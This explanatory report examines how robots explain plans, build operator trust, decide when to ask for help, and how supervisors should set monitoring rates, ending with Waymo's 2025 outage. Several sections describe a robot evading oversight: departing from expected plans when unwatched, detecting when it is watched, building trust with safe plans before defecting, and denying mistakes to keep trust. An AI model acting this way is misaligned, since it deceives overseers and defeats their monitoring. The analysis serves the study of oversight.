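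Adding the risk to both models would help, and Sreedharan and colleagues mention work that extends model reconciliation to plans with uncertain outcomes. But an optimal plan is only the best of the plans that reach the goal, and it may still be too dangerous. If the ridge trip had a 10 per cent chance of disaster and the direct trip 12 per cent, the ridge would be both faster and safer. A truthful explanation would show this, but the operator should still stop both trips. The explanation would therefore have to include the 10 per cent figure as well as the comparison.

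The opposite mistake is to stop a plan just because it is not optimal. Stopping a plan that takes 95 minutes when the best takes 90 would probably waste more time than it saved.

The search also produces no explanation when a bad plan matches the operator's expectations. Suppose a fault in the rover's planner makes it choose four direct crossings, although they take 240 minutes in its own model. The method assumes that the robot's plan is optimal in the robot's model. Unless the software checks this, the search starts with the operator's uncorrected model, where four direct crossings are already the best plan, and stops at once with no corrections to send. The operator then lets the rover go without learning about the sand.

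## Acting as the operator expects, and earning the operator's trust

Instead of explaining the ridge trip, the rover could make the four direct crossings that its operator expects. The operator would have no reason to object when it set off, but the job would take 240 minutes instead of 90. Researchers call this an *explicable plan*, one that is close to what the operator expects even if the robot knows a more efficient one.

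### Measuring how far a plan is from the expected one

Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the operator expects a plan that is optimal in the operator's own model. The *explicability score* of a plan π is based on its distance from the nearest expected plan π′:

E(π) = −min D(π, π′)

A score of zero means that the robot does exactly what the operator expects. The lower the score, the more surprising the plan.

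The distance D is often the extra time a plan takes in the operator's model, compared with the plan the operator expects. Four crossings by the ridge take 180 minutes in that model, 100 more than the expected 80, so they score −100. The single return trip by the ridge scores −∞ because the operator thinks it is impossible.

Another measure divides the number of distinct actions the two plans share by the number that appear in either plan, and subtracts the result from 1. It ignores order and repetition. Suppose the rover's actions are driving out and back by the direct route, and loading and unloading each of two samples. A plan with two direct crossings then contains the same six actions as one with four, so the distance between them is zero, although the operator believes only the plan with four crossings can work. Designers can also ask people to rate plans and fit a formula to the ratings.

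A robot can't find the most explicable plan just by choosing the most expected action at each step. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left, parks and only then switches on its left indicator. The plan looks normal until the last action. Their search therefore keeps looking for more explicable plans after it finds a workable one, up to a cost limit. Sometimes the robot can't carry out the expected plan and has to use the closest one it can.

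### When a message is worth its cost

The rover can also correct part of the operator's model and then act as the operator expects. Let *c* be the time one message takes, in minutes. The table shows which plan the operator would expect after each possible disclosure and how long that plan would actually take the rover.

| What the rover discloses | Plan the operator then expects | Total cost in minutes |
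|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Four direct crossings | 240 |
| Sand | Four crossings by the ridge | 180 + *c* |
| Capacity | Two direct crossings | 120 + *c* |
| Sand and capacity | Two crossings by the ridge | 90 + 2*c* |

If a message takes less than 30 minutes, the rover should disclose both facts and take the ridge. If it takes between 30 and 120 minutes, the rover should disclose only its capacity and drive across the sand. Above 120 minutes, it should disclose neither and make all four direct crossings. Disclosing only the sand is never the best choice, because it always takes 60 minutes longer than disclosing only the capacity.

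Thirty minutes is a long time for communicating one short fact. Sreedharan and colleagues count both the resources the robot uses to send a message and the person's effort in understanding it, but most of the thirty minutes could also be the wait for a radio link. In that case, both facts could share one transmission, and the last row would become 90 + *c*. Disclosing both would then always be better than disclosing the capacity alone, and silence would be best only if the wait exceeded 150 minutes.

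The table also covers only one job, but a correction the operator remembers helps with every later trip. Over ten identical jobs, the total is 900 + 2*c* minutes if the robot discloses both facts, 1,200 + *c* if it discloses only the capacity, and 2,400 if it discloses neither. The thresholds rise from 30 and 120 minutes to 300 and 1,200.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe a more flexible option, the *balanced plan*, which allows some surprise. It minimises a weighted sum of the plan's cost, the cost of the messages and a penalty for whatever still looks wrong to the operator. For example, the rover could disclose its capacity and take the ridge without mentioning the sand. The operator would think the plan 50 minutes too long. If each of those minutes added half a minute to the total, it would be 90 + *c* + 25, or 115 + *c*, which is slightly better than crossing the sand. Full disclosure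 would still be better if *c* were less than 25 minutes.

In the paper's example, a rescue robot's commander has an outdated map of a building. The robot can either clear a passage full of rubble, which is slow but needs little or no explanation, or take its best route and send the commander two corrections. When each message is penalized 50 times as heavily as an ordinary action, clearing the rubble is the better choice.

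If the rover says nothing or discloses only the capacity, the operator's map stays wrong, and the operator may soon notice. The operator expects a direct crossing to take 20 minutes, but by then the rover would be only about a third of the way across, and a plan chosen to avoid surprise would look like a breakdown. The explicability score does not reflect this because the software calculates it from the operator's travel times before the rover leaves.

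Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people also learn from watching a robot act, which can make some messages unnecessary. An operator who sees a rover cross slowly might learn about the sand, but might also suspect a damaged wheel and could stop a rover that was working normally.

### Choosing a plan according to the operator's trust

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for robots that do many jobs under the same operator. The robot acts as the operator expects while trust is low. Once trust is high, it switches to more efficient plans without explaining them, because an operator who trusts the robot watches it less and is less likely to be surprised.

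The method divides trust into levels and assumes that the robot can find out the current one, for example by asking. At each level *i*, the operator watches with probability ω(*i*), which falls as trust rises. Before each job, the robot chooses between the expected plan, its own cheapest plan and a compromise. Trust then changes as follows:

| Robot's plan | Operator | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
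| Fully as expected | Watching or not | Up one level |
| Not as expected | Not watching | Up one level |
| Not as expected | Watching | Unchanged or down one level |

When trust is already at the top level, it stays there where it would otherwise rise. When the operator sees an unexpected plan, trust is more likely to fall the further the plan is from the expected one. If the operator doesn't watch, an unexpected plan raises trust as much as an expected one, because the operator learns only that the robot reached its goal.

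The expected cost of an unexpected plan is

(1 − ω) × *C* + ω × *S*

where *C* is the cost of completing it and *S* is the cost if the operator stops it. *S* includes the part of the plan already carried out and a penalty for not finishing the job.

Suppose an unexplained ridge trip takes the rover 90 minutes if the operator isn't watching, and 840 if the operator sees it and stops it. The expected plan of four direct crossings takes 240 minutes, 600 fewer than the stopped trip. If the operator watches 70 per cent of the time, the ridge trip takes 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 840 = 615 minutes on average, so the rover should make the direct crossings. If the operator watches 10 per cent of the time, the average falls to 165 minutes and the ridge is better.

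The robot also has to consider how each choice affects later jobs. Suppose the operator watches 10 per cent of the time at the top level of trust and always stops a ridge trip on seeing one. On average, the rover completes nine trips unseen, the operator stops the tenth, and one job done as the operator expects restores the lost trust. These 11 jobs take 9 × 90 + 840 + 240 = 1,890 minutes, or about 172 each. Even if regaining trust took many more jobs, the average would stay below 240, because each extra job would take 240 minutes.

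### The rover demonstration and the study

Zahedi and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated Mars rover with a capability gap much like the one in the running example. The rover could store soil, rock and metal samples together, but its supervisor believed it had to empty its store before taking another sample. At the four levels of trust, the supervisor watched 100, 74, 49 and 24 per cent of the time.

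The software chose the expected plan at the three lowest trust levels and the lowest-cost plan at the highest. Starting from the lowest level, its expected total cost was 179.34, with later costs counting for less than earlier ones, compared with 415.89 for always acting as expected. The two strategies differ only at the highest level, so the entire reduction came from unexplained plans carried out when the supervisor was usually not watching. No people took part, and the result depends on the assumed rules for how trust changes.

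The researchers then recruited 79 people, nearly all of them university students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds, using maps that differed from the robot's. In each round, participants could either watch the robot and stop it if they chose, or label images for 100 extra points. They gained 100 points if the robot reached its goal and 50 if they stopped it for doing something wrong, and lost 200 if it failed. After each round they rated their trust in the robot, and that rating determined its next task.

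The robot followed the trust-aware strategy for 24 participants, always acted as expected for 18, always took its optimal plan for 17, and chose between the two plans at random for 20. The researchers excluded anyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer. The published statistics imply that 52 people remained, in groups of 18, 10, 13 and 11. The robot's behavior could affect whether participants watched, so the exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. The exclusions also removed the people who watched least, even though the method is meant to reduce the need to watch.

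Trust in the last round, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware strategy, 0.55 when the robot chose at random and 0.39 when it always took its most efficient plan. Trust rose fastest when the robot always acted as expected, but the difference from the trust-aware strategy was not statistically significant.

The combined cost of the robot's plans and the participants' watching averaged 156 with the trust-aware strategy and 3,170 when the robot always acted as expected. Most of this gap comes from the fourth map, which participants reached only at the highest level of trust. On that map, the expected plan had a cost of 500, while the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 19. No expected plan on the other three maps had a cost above 17. Six rounds of the expected plan on the fourth map would add 3,000 to a participant's total. The study shows that acting as expected can be very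 wasteful, but the size of the saving depends mainly on how the researchers designed the fourth map.

The reported *t* value for total cost, 9.63, does not fit the other published figures. A *t* value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. With groups of 18 and 10 and the printed standard deviations of 41.18 and 4,044.63, it should be about 3.2, or about 2.4 if the test allows the groups to vary by different amounts.

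The larger standard deviation is probably the mistake. If no round can add more than 500 plus three minutes of watching to a participant's total, no total can exceed 5,030, and the standard deviation for ten people can't exceed about 2,650. Dividing the printed figure by three gives 1,348, and the test then gives 9.63. Three is the square root of nine, one less than the number of people in that group, so someone may have skipped that division when calculating the printed figure. The reported *t* is probably right.

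The study measured trust and cost, not the accuracy of oversight. The method assumes that the robot's map is correct, and both of the robot's plans reached the goal on that map, so participants had no harmful plan to catch.

People also differ in how their trust changes. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 people to supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors and to report changes in their trust. About 59 per cent gained and lost trust at similar speeds, 33 per cent lost it quickly and regained it slowly, and 8 per cent did the opposite. A robot that applied one rule to all of them would misjudge how closely some of them were watching.

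### How often the operator needs to watch

The operator can also influence which plan the robot chooses by deciding how often to watch. In *To Monitor Or Not*, Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) treat this as a game between a supervisor and a robot whose software minimises the robot's own costs. Minimising those costs may conflict with the supervisor's wishes if, for instance, the robot is rented from a company or serves several supervisors.

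The robot in this game does not know exactly what its supervisor will accept. It can choose a demanding plan that every possible supervisor would accept or a less demanding one that some would consider unsafe. The supervisor can check the plan in advance, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. Checking and watching take effort, but the supervisor is worst off when an unacceptable plan runs unnoticed. Sengupta and colleagues assume that the robot never shows one plan and then carries out another.

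If the supervisor would object to the easier plan, no fixed pair of choices by the supervisor and the robot is stable. When the supervisor always watches, the robot chooses the acceptable plan, so watching becomes a waste of time. Once the supervisor stops, the robot switches to the easier plan, and watching becomes worthwhile again. The supervisor can break this cycle by watching at random, just often enough that the robot gains nothing by choosing the easier plan.

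With the rover's numbers, an unwatched ridge trip saves 150 minutes compared with the expected plan, and a stopped one loses 600. If the operator watches with probability *q*, the expected plan costs the rover less when

600*q* > 150(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above 0.2. Watching just over 20 per cent of the time removes the incentive to depart from the expected plan. In the study by Zahedi and colleagues, people at the highest level of trust still watched about 23 per cent of the time, which would be enough here.

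Sengupta and colleagues calculate how often a supervisor needs to watch an office robot that delivers coffee and a parcel. Carrying both on one tray saves the robot 4.26 units of cost, but one supervisor thinks the coffee might spill on the parcel. If that supervisor sees the robot doing this and stops it, the robot loses 8.74 units. The supervisor therefore needs to watch 4.26/(4.26 + 8.74), or about 33 per cent, of the time.

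This supervisor would lose less by checking plans in advance than by watching deliveries. The robot loses less when the supervisor rejects a plan before it starts, so the supervisor would have to check about 43 per cent of plans. But the supervisor loses only 0.95 units per check, compared with 8 for watching a whole delivery. The supervisor's average loss per job would be about 0.4 units from checking and 2.6 from watching.

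The 33 per cent figure is based on the assumption that the supervisor will object. If the robot's software estimates only a 50 per cent chance of an objection, being watched deters the robot less, and the supervisor would have to watch about 66 per cent of the time. For the rover, the rate would rise from 20 to 40 per cent. The method also fails if the robot can detect when someone is watching. If an operator has to request a video stream from a rover, the request reveals that the operator is watching.

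In a study by Sengupta and colleagues, 32 graduate students divided an hour between watching this robot and marking exam papers for pay. On the first of five attempts, five students came close to the best division, 18 watched too much, and nine watched too little and lost money when the robot chose the risky plan. Most moved closer to the best division with practice. A real operator would get such clear feedback only if someone later discovered a violation the operator had not seen.

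Even perfect deterrence only makes the robot conform to the operator's model. In this game, the rover's ridge trip counts as the risky plan because the operator would object to it, although it is the best plan available. An operator who watches 20 per cent of the time makes the rover spend 240 minutes on a job it could do in 90.

### Whether earned trust weakens oversight

Zahedi and colleagues want the operator to watch less as trust grows, while Sengupta and colleagues want the operator to keep watching often enough to prevent unexpected plans. The better approach depends largely on how often the robot is wrong when its model differs from the operator's.

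With the earlier costs for 100 surprising plans, an operator who stops every one always loses 5,000 points. One who trusts the robot, watches 10 per cent of the time and stops the surprises they see loses the following on average:

| Harmful plans out of 100 | Average loss when watching 10 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 9,500 |

The trusting operator also has 90 per cent of the time free for other work, but if 10 of the plans are harmful, that operator loses almost twice as much as one who is always suspicious.

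The robot's record may not show the operator which of these cases applies. While trust is low, the robot follows plans that the operator already considers sensible, so its successes show only that it can carry out those plans. Suppose again that the rover's rack has cracked and holds one sample, while its software still lists a capacity of two. Four direct crossings with one sample each would all succeed and raise the operator's trust. The rover would first try to carry two samples when the operator had largely stopped watching, and its earlier successes, however many, would be no evidence that the rack could hold both.

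Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the robot has a correct model of the task. They write that it is acceptable for the robot to build complete trust and go unwatched only if this assumption holds. If the model might be wrong, they suggest that the robot should allow for a small chance of failing while unobserved, which would bring a heavy penalty and a rapid loss of trust. They compare this with the off-switch game, in which a robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to let a person switch it off.

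For example, suppose that nobody watches the ridge trip and that the rover would lose 3,000 minutes if it failed. The trip saves 150 minutes if it succeeds, so the rover should give up the saving once the chance of failure exceeds about 5 per cent. But a rover with no information about the crack would greatly underestimate that chance.

Sengupta and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a robot could choose safe plans to get a person used to not watching, then break that trust when the stakes are high. The trust-aware robot also starts with expected plans and departs from them later, but for a harmless purpose. An operator who sees only the early jobs can't tell the two robots apart.

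Trust is also risky to optimize for, because honesty does not always maintain it best. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how people respond when a delivery robot fails. People with high trust kept it with a probability of 0.88 if the robot denied the mistake and 0.83 if it gave a detailed explanation. When trust was already low, denial did nothing to restore it, while a detailed explanation had a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The difference at high trust is small, but software designed only to keep trust high would choose denial.

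The rover could often avoid this dispute by explaining the ridge trip. In the method of Zahedi and colleagues, a plan that makes sense after an explanation raises trust just as an expected one does. If each message takes five minutes, the explained trip takes 100 minutes and the operator has no reason to stop it. An unexplained trip takes 90 + 750ω minutes on average, so it is quicker only if the operator watches less than about 1.3 per cent of the time. But neither the rover demonstration nor the study included a robot that explained its plans, and Zahedi and colleagues leave open whether people trust a robot equally when its plan makes sense only after an explanation.

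## When the robot should speak up, and how much it should say

The rover could send its operator hundreds of facts about the ridge trip, but most would not affect whether the operator stops it. Each message also takes time to send and read. Designers can choose among messages by estimating each message's *value of information*, which is how much it lowers the expected loss from the operator's decision, not counting the time spent sending and reading it.

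### What one message is worth

As before, stopping any plan loses 50 points and letting a harmful plan run loses 1,000. Let *p* be the probability that a plan is harmful, given what the operator already knows. Without a message, the operator does whatever loses less on average, so the expected loss is 50 or 1,000*p*, whichever is smaller. If a message showed for certain whether the plan was harmful, the operator would stop only harmful plans, and the expected loss would be 50*p*. The value of the message is the difference:

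V = min(50, 1,000*p*) − 50*p*

| Probability of harm | Decision without the message | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Let the plan run | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 5% | Either | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 10% | Stop | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 50% | Stop | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100% | Stop | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The message is worth most at 5 per cent, where stopping the plan and letting it run are equally good bets.

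Real messages are less reliable. Suppose a warning appears for 80 per cent of harmful plans but also for 20 per cent of good ones. The warning is worth 17 points when 10 per cent of plans are harmful and about 5 points when 2 per cent are. It is worth nothing when 20 per cent are harmful, because a plan without a warning still has a 6 per cent chance of being harmful and the operator should stop it anyway. It is also worth nothing when 1 per cent are harmful, because a plan with a warning has only a 4 per cent chance of being harmful and should still run.

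A message that can't change the current decision may still improve a later one. If the rover had only one sample to fetch today, the operator wouldn't yet need to know that it can carry two. But if there were a 30 per cent chance that knowing this would change a later decision, and that change were worth 45 points, telling the operator now would be worth 13.5 points on average.

The value of two messages together can also differ from the sum of their separate values. An operator told only about the sand, or only about the carrying capacity, would still not see why the ridge plan is right and might stop it. In that case, neither fact helps alone, but sending both prevents a false stop. The software therefore has to evaluate combinations of messages, because it would send neither if it evaluated each one separately.

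### Four reporting policies

A robot can report everything, report only on request, report when the operator seems about to make a mistake, or ask for help when it is unsure. The earlier example shows how these policies differ. The operator finds 100 of the 1,000 plans surprising and expects the other 900, and each group contains 10 harmful plans. If the robot sends no messages, the operator stops every surprising plan, lets the rest run, and loses 15,000 points.

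Suppose sending and reading each message carries a 5-point penalty, and each message contains enough facts for the operator to judge the plan correctly. Suppose also that under the policy of asking for help, the robot is unsure about 50 of the expected plans, including 6 of the harmful ones.

| Policy | Messages | Good plans stopped | Harmful plans that run | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nothing | 0 | 90 | 10 | 15,000 |
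| Report everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Report on request | 100 | 0 | 10 | 11,000 |
| Report when the operator's likely decision looks wrong | 100 | 0 | 10 | 11,000 |
| Ask for help when unsure | 50 | 90 | 4 | 9,550 |
| Combine the last two | 150 | 0 | 4 | 5,550 |

Reporting everything works well only if the operator reads all 1,000 messages carefully. A message about an expected plan is worth 10.6 points on average, so reporting those plans is not worthwhile if the penalty per message is higher than that. Reporting surprising plans is worthwhile until the penalty reaches 45 points.

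Reporting on request misses the harmful plans that nobody thinks to ask about. The third policy also misses them, because the robot's software would have chosen another plan if it had rated the first as harmful. The only mistake it can predict is the operator stopping a plan it rates as good. The two policies have the same total here, but with an unprompted report the operator on Earth doesn't have to wait for an answer from Mars.

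The third policy can even do harm if the robot sends only its verdict, because it would send "this plan is good" for all 100 surprising plans, including the 10 harmful ones. An operator who believed these messages would lose twice as much on the 100 plans as one who stopped them all. A message helps only if it differs between good and harmful plans, and a list of facts that the operator can check may do so.

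The penalty for sending a message also depends on what else the operator is doing. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) gives the example of delivery robots in a hospital, where the rest of the fleet should avoid distracting the operator while one robot does something risky. A message that carries a 5-point penalty when the operator is not busy may carry a far larger one at such a moment.

### Three levels of transparency

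Human factors researchers call the amount an interface reveals about a robot its *agent transparency*. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) quotes a 2014 definition by Chen, Procci and colleagues, which covers how well an interface helps the operator understand an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness and has three levels:

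| Level | What the robot reveals | Example for the rover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, current state and intended actions | One return trip by the ridge |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it has considered | There is sand on the direct route, and the rover can carry two samples |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts and how uncertain that is | Both samples back in 90 minutes, with a 2 per cent chance of failure |

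If the rover sent only level 1 information, its operator would stop the trip. Adding the level 3 forecast wouldn't help much, because the operator thinks the predicted outcome is impossible. The disagreement is about level 2 facts. But level 2 could also include the recalibrated camera and hundreds of other details, and the model doesn't specify which to send.

A robot can also reveal what it assumes about the operator, which *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* calls robot-of-human transparency. If the rover displayed its assumption that the operator already knew its carrying capacity, the operator could correct the assumption before it led to a poor explanation.

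Experiments don't show that more transparency reliably improves performance or reduces workload. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants were either allowed or required to examine information about the state of the world and the AI's assessments of possible trajectories. Becoming more aware took more effort, but participants found the work less frustrating and thought they had performed better. The information about the world didn't change their trust in the AI's capabilities.

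*Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) compared four transparency modes in games with several people and robots. Trust differed significantly between the modes, but a performance rating did not, and neither did participants' familiarity with the situation or their ratings of how unstable and variable it was. Performance may still have differed by too little for the study to detect, but people may trust an interface more without any clear sign that they perform better with it. These ratings also don't measure whether an operator would stop the right plans.

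### Which steps of a plan to announce first

Even at level 1, the robot must choose how to announce a long plan. Persiani and Hellström (2025) found in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* that listing the steps in order conveys a plan slowly. Their software estimates how likely the listener thinks each possible plan is, then announces the steps that would most raise that probability for the robot's real plan. These are usually steps that few of the other plans contain.

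Suppose an operator considers four plans equally likely, because the rover might take the ridge or one other route, and might carry one or two samples at a time. All four plans include driving to the site, so if the rover announces that step, the operator still gives the real plan a 25 per cent chance. If the rover announces that it will take the ridge, that rules out two plans and raises the chance to 50 per cent. If it then announces that it will load both samples together, only the real plan remains.

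Persiani and Hellström tested the method with 10 participants, who had to work out what a simulated warehouse robot was doing. In each of 12 scenarios, the robot's goal was to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants saw the plan one step at a time, and after each step they chose one of three possible goals or answered that they didn't know. Plans averaged about nine steps.

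When the software chose the steps, 85 per cent of participants' answers were correct after a fifth of the plan, or about two steps. Participants needed about half the plan to do as well when the steps came in reverse order, and almost all of it when they came in plan order. The software usually began with the objects and the exit, because these reveal the goal, from which people can infer much of the rest of the plan.

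The rover's operator already knows the goal, so announcing it would help less. The method also assumes that the listener and the robot have the same model of the robot's actions. An operator who thinks the rover can carry only one sample gives the real plan a probability of zero, and announcing the plan's steps cannot raise that. "Load both samples" would sound like a fault. The rover therefore has to tell the operator that it can carry two samples before it announces the step that depends on this.

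### Asking for help with a known failure rate

Sometimes the operator has the better information, and the robot should ask for it. In Burks, Ray and colleagues' *HARPS* (2021), a simulated drone searches for a moving target with an incomplete map, while a remote operator watches surveillance cameras. The drone's planner treats asking a question as an action, like flying somewhere, and decides what to ask and when. The drone caught the target about twice as often with an operator's help as it did alone. *HARPS* also describes earlier planners that weigh the drawbacks of asking against the value of the answer and estimate how accurate and available the person is.

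Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo for robots that use a language model to choose their next step. Someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model assigns a confidence to each option, but these figures can be badly wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past examples to build a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

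1. Researchers collect examples, 400 in these experiments, and label the correct next step in each.
2. For each example, the language model proposes four options, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a confidence. The software subtracts the confidence in the correct option from 1 to get an error score.
3. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. The software finds the score *q* that a share of about 1 − ε of the examples do not exceed.
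4. In a new situation, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 15 per cent and *q* turns out to be 0.8. The software then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl has 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot asks. If they have 0.90 and 0.05, it picks up the plastic bowl. For tasks with several steps, the software uses the lowest confidence that the model gave to any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

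In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model had seen. The target success rate was 75 per cent. The robot completed 74 per cent of tasks with KnowNo and 38 per cent without help. With KnowNo, it asked for help at 58 per cent of steps, while a simpler method without calibration had to ask at 72 per cent to plan equally well. But KnowNo asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials, so a person supervising ten such robots would be interrupted during almost every task.

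A weaker language model also makes more work for the operator. In tests of planning for a kitchen robot, KnowNo asked for help in 67 per cent of cases with PaLM-2L and 86 per cent with the weaker GPT-3.5, though it reached its 85 per cent target with both.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- New situations must come from the same range of situations as the examples. A rover entering unfamiliar terrain may not meet this condition.
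- The text given to the language model must describe the surroundings correctly.
- The robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses. In the kitchen tests with a real robot, KnowNo's plans were right 87 per cent of the time, but the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks.
- The person must give the right answer.

Wang and colleagues add that the guarantee doesn't cover physical uncertainty, and that a robot needs other permitted actions when a communication delay holds up the answer. The guarantee is also an average over many situations, so the success rate may differ between them.

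The last condition is the most serious for an operator with a poorer map. A person who asks for a bowl knows which one they mean. But if the rover asked its operator to choose between the ridge and the direct route, the operator would pick the direct route, and the rover would give up a good plan for a bad one. KnowNo is better suited to questions about what the operator wants. When the rover asks about terrain, it should send its findings with the question.

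### Asking because the operator might interfere

A robot can also ask for help because it expects the operator to interrupt. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. It succeeded in 97 per cent of easy attempts and 75 per cent of hard ones, in which obstacles blocked the arm's direct path. Participants could take over or let it continue. The team gained 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure, gained 1 when the robot asked for help, and gained nothing when the person took over uninvited.

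The researchers estimated from the behaviour of 33 participants that people let the robot attempt a hard task 94 per cent of the time when their trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard task has a 75 per cent chance of gaining 3 points and a 25 per cent chance of losing 4, so it averages 1.25 points. Allowing for interruptions, an attempt averages about 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking always scores 1. The best strategy the researchers calculated was therefore to ask on hard tasks unless the estimated probability of high trust was above 0.73, and never to ask on easy ones.

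In a second experiment, with usable data from 18 participants, the median score was 84 with a robot that used this strategy and 69 with one that never asked. Participants also trusted the robot that used the strategy more. The researchers estimated that a robot that always asked on hard tasks would have scored about as well as the one that never asked, so the benefit could have come from estimating trust. But the experiment did not include a robot that always asked on hard tasks, so it didn't test this directly.

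The researchers also suggest that a robot can restore the operator's trust by asking for help on a hard task. They estimate a probability of 0.13 that one request turns low trust into high trust, but the uncertainty is 0.17, so the effect could be zero.

This robot stops asking when the operator's trust is high, which poorly serves the operator's need to catch failures. Its chance of failing a hard task is 25 per cent whether or not the operator trusts it, and people are least likely to step in when their trust is high. The strategy makes sense under the experiment's scoring, where a failure loses only 4 points. If a failure lost 1,000 points and a stop lost 50, a robot with a 25 per cent chance of failing should ask every time.

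### When a whole fleet asks at once

Robotaxi companies use remote help on a much larger scale. Waymo's driverless taxis can send questions to remote staff, who answer them but do not normally drive the cars. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they should proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

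In a more detailed account to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. The cars wait for an answer, so some stood still at dark intersections. At 5:46 pm, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later.

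Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area, but this figure includes ordinary traffic delays, so it doesn't measure the harm slow answers caused. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* mentions 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. It also reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, whereas Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Both problems may have contributed.

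Waymo told the hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its entire fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each person. This can work as long as few cars need help at once. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 requests arrived every minute, the backlog would grow by 60 each minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take over four minutes to reach a person.

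A request that makes sense for one car can be a mistake for the fleet, because it delays the other cars' requests. If a confirmation gains a car 45 points and each minute of waiting loses it 10, the car should wait no longer than four and a half minutes. After that, it would do better to use its own judgement or pull over, if it can do so safely. To make this comparison, the car needs an estimate of the current waiting time.

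The requests also had a common cause, so one answer could have helped many cars. Waymo has since added a staff alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. These measures may not be enough once traffic has jammed. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

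Fewer questions also mean fewer checks by people. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, but it doesn't report in either of its accounts how often staff told a car not to proceed. It adds in its filing that an expert sometimes has to review a case to tell whether a stopped car needed help. Without the refusal rate, outsiders can't judge how much safety the confirmations provided or how much Waymo can safely cut them.

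Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rule-making. Cyprus Mail also quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who said that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

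### The order of the rover's messages

Suppose the operator can see the rover's plan for the ridge trip and is about to stop it. The rover estimates a 2 per cent chance that the trip will be harmful, and this estimate is reliable. It should send its messages in the following order:

1. **Any sign of danger that the estimate doesn't include.** An example is a sensor reading that doesn't fit a rack holding two samples. This goes first because the next message will make the operator more willing to let the plan run. If the plan is harmful, a warning that leads the operator to stop it saves 950 points. If there is no such sign, the rover skips this message.
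2. **Its carrying capacity and the sand, together.** Without these facts, the operator stops the trip and loses 50 points. With them, the operator can let it run at an expected loss of 20, so the pair is worth 30. Within the message, the capacity comes first because it also helps the operator to understand later trips on other routes.
3. **The 2 per cent estimate and its main assumptions, that the ridge is firm and the rack holds two samples.** The estimate shows that the risk is below the 5 per cent limit. The assumptions give an engineer who has seen a crack in the rack a reason to stop the trip after all. Certainty about whether the trip was harmful would be worth another 19 points, so at 5 points per message, listing the assumptions separately pays if it helps people catch more than about a quarter of harmful trips.
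4. **A question, if the answer could change the plan and would arrive in time.** The rover shouldn't ask whether the operator still wants the second sample, because fetching only one would take the same 90-minute trip. It should ask if the operator might know of a danger on the ridge that its own sensors can't detect.
5. **Progress that differs from the forecast.** If the first crossing takes much longer than 45 minutes, the operator may still be able to help. Reports that everything is going as expected can wait. A new sign of danger goes straight to the top of the list.
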